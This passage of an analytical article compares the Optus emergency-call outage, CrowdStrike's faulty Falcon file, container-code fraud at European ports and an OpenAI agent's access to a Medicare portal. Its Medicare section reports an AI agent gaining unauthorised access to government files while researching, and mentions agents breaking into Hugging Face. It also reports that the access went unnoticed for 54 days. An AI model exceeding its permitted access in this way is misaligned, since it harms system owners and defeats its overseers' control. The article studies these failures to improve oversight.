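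Early reports linked four deaths to the outage. Chisholm gave three, and Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) gives two. In July 2026 the communications regulator took Optus to court. ACMA (2026) alleges that on 1,005 occasions the company breached its duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it. At a maximum of A$250,000 per breach, any penalty the Federal Court imposes could exceed A$251 million.

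### Three reviewers and a missing step

Three Nokia employees had passed the faulty procedure in human review, so the failure does not show that Optus and Nokia needed a lower escalation threshold.

Like the Nevada seismometers that shared a communications link, the three reviewers were probably not independent checks. They worked for the same company, read the same document and may all have used the 2022 procedure as their standard for a correct one. A fourth reviewer in the same position might have added very little.

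The Schott review blames staff for not following the correct process. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer who did the work followed a peer-reviewed procedure exactly as written, and that the review never establishes why the person who chose the label "no impact" thought it was right. The blog's knowledge of the network comes only from the review, but its objection matters for setting thresholds because managers who don't know how staff choose labels can do little to make them more accurate.

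The skipped reviews might have worked better than the peer reviews. Peer reviewers read the listed steps and can easily overlook a missing one. There is no way to know whether a change board would have asked what would happen to emergency calls while the gateway was locked, or would have accepted the "no impact" entry at the top of the form without question.

A test call would have depended less on anyone's judgement. Optus declared a major incident 20 minutes after the ambulance service contacted it and prompted it to make test calls. The same test just after midnight, from a phone that used the locked gateway, would probably have exposed the fault 13 hours sooner. Test calls can occupy emergency operators, though, and Australian rules require carriers to take steps to minimise calls that aren't genuine. *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026), from the regulator ACMA, lists a direction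 to Optus to provide information about its outage testing before system changes. Optus has since expanded automated call testing and created a team that constantly monitors Triple Zero calls, according to The Nightly's *Singtel flags Optus minority stake sale as telco faces pressure*.

An older setting may have made the outage worse. Some Google Pixel phones had been unable to reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call, so Optus had cut the time a phone spends on one emergency attempt from 600 seconds to 10 to make phones retry sooner. Other Australian carriers typically use between 150 and 600 seconds. During the outage, the short timer appears to have made phones less likely to switch to another network, and Optus has restored it to 600 seconds. Someone reviewing either the firewall job or the timer change would have had little reason to consider how the short timer would affect calls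 if a gateway was locked.

### CrowdStrike's data file

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that runs on customers' computers and looks for attacks. The company can change it by releasing a new version of the code or by sending the existing version a content file that specifies what to look for.

In 2024, CrowdStrike released new sensor versions much more cautiously than content files. New versions went through long testing and a staged release, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content files were meant to counter new attacks quickly, so every hour of checking delayed protection. An automated validator examined each file, which then went to all the sensors online. The option to stay behind applied only to the sensor's code, so customers that had chosen it, such as an airline with a cautious update policy, still received the new content files.

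The faulty file was for a new capability that CrowdStrike had added to the sensor in February 2024. The company sent out the first content for it on 5 March and more in April, according to Converge Digest's *Crowdstrike posts Root Cause Analysis on July 19th Incident* (2024). Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* reports that the template for these files had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The early files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The file sent on 19 July required a specific match in that field, so the sensor tried to read the missing value and Windows crashed.

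CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes this file as released "as part of regular operations". The earlier files probably made it look safe, but none had tested the 21st field. An auditor who checked a random sample of past releases would have found no problems. The common-cause error was in the sensor for about five months before any file triggered it.

More than 8 million Windows systems restarted repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banking and healthcare among the services affected. Alaska's state troopers warned that many 911 call centres in the state were not working correctly. A container terminal in Gdańsk, Poland, and the parcel carriers UPS and FedEx also reported problems. It is unclear how many emergency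 calls failed or how much cargo arrived late.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing couldn't download a corrected one, so staff had to repair many machines by hand. By 29 July, the number of sensors online was about 99% of its level before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). A company can reverse a change to a content file by sending another a few minutes later, but only if the computers receiving it still work. A classifier that sorted actions by reversibility would have needed to consider what a faulty file could do, as well as how easily CrowdStrike could replace it.

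This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* reports that CrowdStrike added validation when engineers build the sensor, further checks while it runs, and security reviews by outside firms. The company also began releasing content files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

The validation addresses this mismatch, while staged release also limits the damage from faults that nobody has thought of. If a bad file went first to 1% of 8 million computers and CrowdStrike waited an hour before continuing, about 80,000 would crash. The delay would also leave the other 99% without protection for an extra hour against whatever attack the file described. That is probably a good trade for most files, but it might not be during a fast-moving attack. An emergency exception to the staging rule would bring back the risk of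 a bad file reaching every computer at once.

### Container release codes in Antwerp and Rotterdam

The gate software at the ports of Antwerp and Rotterdam worked as designed. Each container received a reference code once someone had paid for its transport, and a driver who gave the correct code could collect the container. eucrim's *Criminal Infiltration of EU Ports*, a summary of a report by the EU police agency Europol, calls the abuse of these codes "PIN code fraud".

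Smugglers hide drugs in a container, often a legitimate company's, and get its code from a corrupt insider. They then send their own driver to collect it, posing as the customer's driver. The method attracted gangs because they had to corrupt only one person to get the code. The Maritime Executive's *Europol says corruption is enabling crime gangs to infiltrate ports* reports that bribes in the ports may reach hundreds of thousands of euros.

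The release was a routine port action. A valid code satisfied the rule, so nobody had a reason to review the collection, and it would have looked like an ordinary pickup in the log. Signs of a problem appeared later, away from the point of release. In 2018 the port of Rotterdam discovered that containers were going missing, turning up in the wrong places or being dumped, according to TradeWinds, a shipping news site. By the time Europol reported on the method, gangs had used it to move more than 200 tonnes of cocaine through the two ports.

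A lower review threshold would probably have achieved little. The code was correct, the container was real and the paperwork could be in order, so nothing unusual would have raised a risk score. Random audits would not have worked well either. If an average load weighed one tonne, 200 tonnes would be about 200 containers over several years. A clerk who checked 1% of all collections would have seen about two of them, and would have noticed something wrong only by phoning the customer to ask which haulier it had sent.

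EU ports handle more than 90 million containers a year, and authorities can physically inspect only 2% to 10% of them, so inspectors can't make up for a stolen code. They do better when they have information the smugglers didn't control. OCCRP's *Inside Job*, an investigation into a hacker who worked for cocaine traffickers, describes a routine check in Costa Rica in which police noticed that a container's weight didn't match the declared figure. Among the ornamental plants inside, they found briefcases holding 5,048 packages, most containing pure cocaine. The plant company was not accused of any wrongdoing. Police stopped the container before it reached the gate in Europe, where a stolen code could have been used.

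Both ports have been replacing the codes with digital permissions. In Rotterdam's Secure Chain system, the shipping line gives a named company the right to collect a container, and that company passes the right to its haulier through the port's shared data system. Antwerp's Certified Pick up follows the same principle. A clerk can no longer copy a number from a screen and sell it. Someone at a company that holds the right could still misuse it, as could a thief who had taken over a haulier's account, but investigators would have a record of who passed the right to whom.

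### The Medicare portal and 84 days of silence

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was researching public medical spending, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Many tier systems would class looking up statistics as low-impact.

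The dates in the table come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog that collects press and company accounts, and Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI gives the discovery date only as mid-August.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accesses the portal | 18 June | 0 |
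| OpenAI discovers it | 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 84 |
| The agency reads the email | 11 September | 85 |
| The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 15 September | 89 |
| The prime minister makes it public | 23 September | 97 |
| The government announces a task force | 25 September | 99 |

OpenAI failed to notice what its agent had done for 54 days, then failed to disclose it for another 30. The Australian government also failed to detect the access and learned of it only from OpenAI. OpenAI says it wanted to complete its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

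OpenAI found the June access in an August review of earlier training and evaluation activity. It began that review because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Without that incident, the access could have stayed hidden for longer. A small random sample of the agent's jobs would probably have missed it, and the review was possible only because OpenAI still had the records from June.

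Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". The task force will examine how far the access went, why government systems did not detect it, the state of Australia's cyber defences and whether OpenAI is criminally liable.

### Threshold, permission or monitoring

The four cases had different weak points, so the same remedy wouldn't suit all of them.

| Case | What took the action | What mainly failed | How people found out | Time to discovery |
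|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optus | Engineers following a procedure | Threshold, then monitoring | The ambulance service got in touch | About 13 hours |
| CrowdStrike | Software that distributed updates | Threshold | Computers crashed | Minutes |
| Antwerp and Rotterdam | Rule-based release of containers | Permission | Containers went missing | Not known |
| Medicare portal | AI agent | Monitoring, after the agent exceeded its permitted access | OpenAI reviewed old records | 54 days |

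Optus and CrowdStrike both had a stricter process available but did not use it because of how the change was labelled. In each case the label seems to have described the change's impact if everything worked. The Optus firewall upgrade would have had no impact if calls had taken another route, and the CrowdStrike content file would have been harmless if the sensor had been able to read it. It would be better to choose the label by asking what depends on the equipment and what would happen to those services if the change failed. At Optus, those services included emergency calls in several states.

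At the two ports, a clerk reviewing more collections would mostly have approved them, because the codes were valid. The fault was that anyone who held the code could collect the container, so the ports had to tie the right to collect to a particular company. The Medicare dates show only how long it took people to find out, not whether a threshold would have stopped the agent.

How quickly people noticed these failures had little to do with how much damage they did. CrowdStrike's fault did enormous damage, and its customers knew at once because their screens went blue. Optus's failure was harder to see because ordinary calls still worked. The Medicare portal apparently kept working as normal. An operator with limited time for audits might therefore start with the actions that could go wrong while everything still seemed to work.

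A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Optus sent its outage notice to the wrong email address, according to SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*, and the communications minister told parliament she learned of the outage only the next day. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Operators could easily test their warning channels by sending a clearly marked practice warning to each authority they would have to notify and timing the reply.
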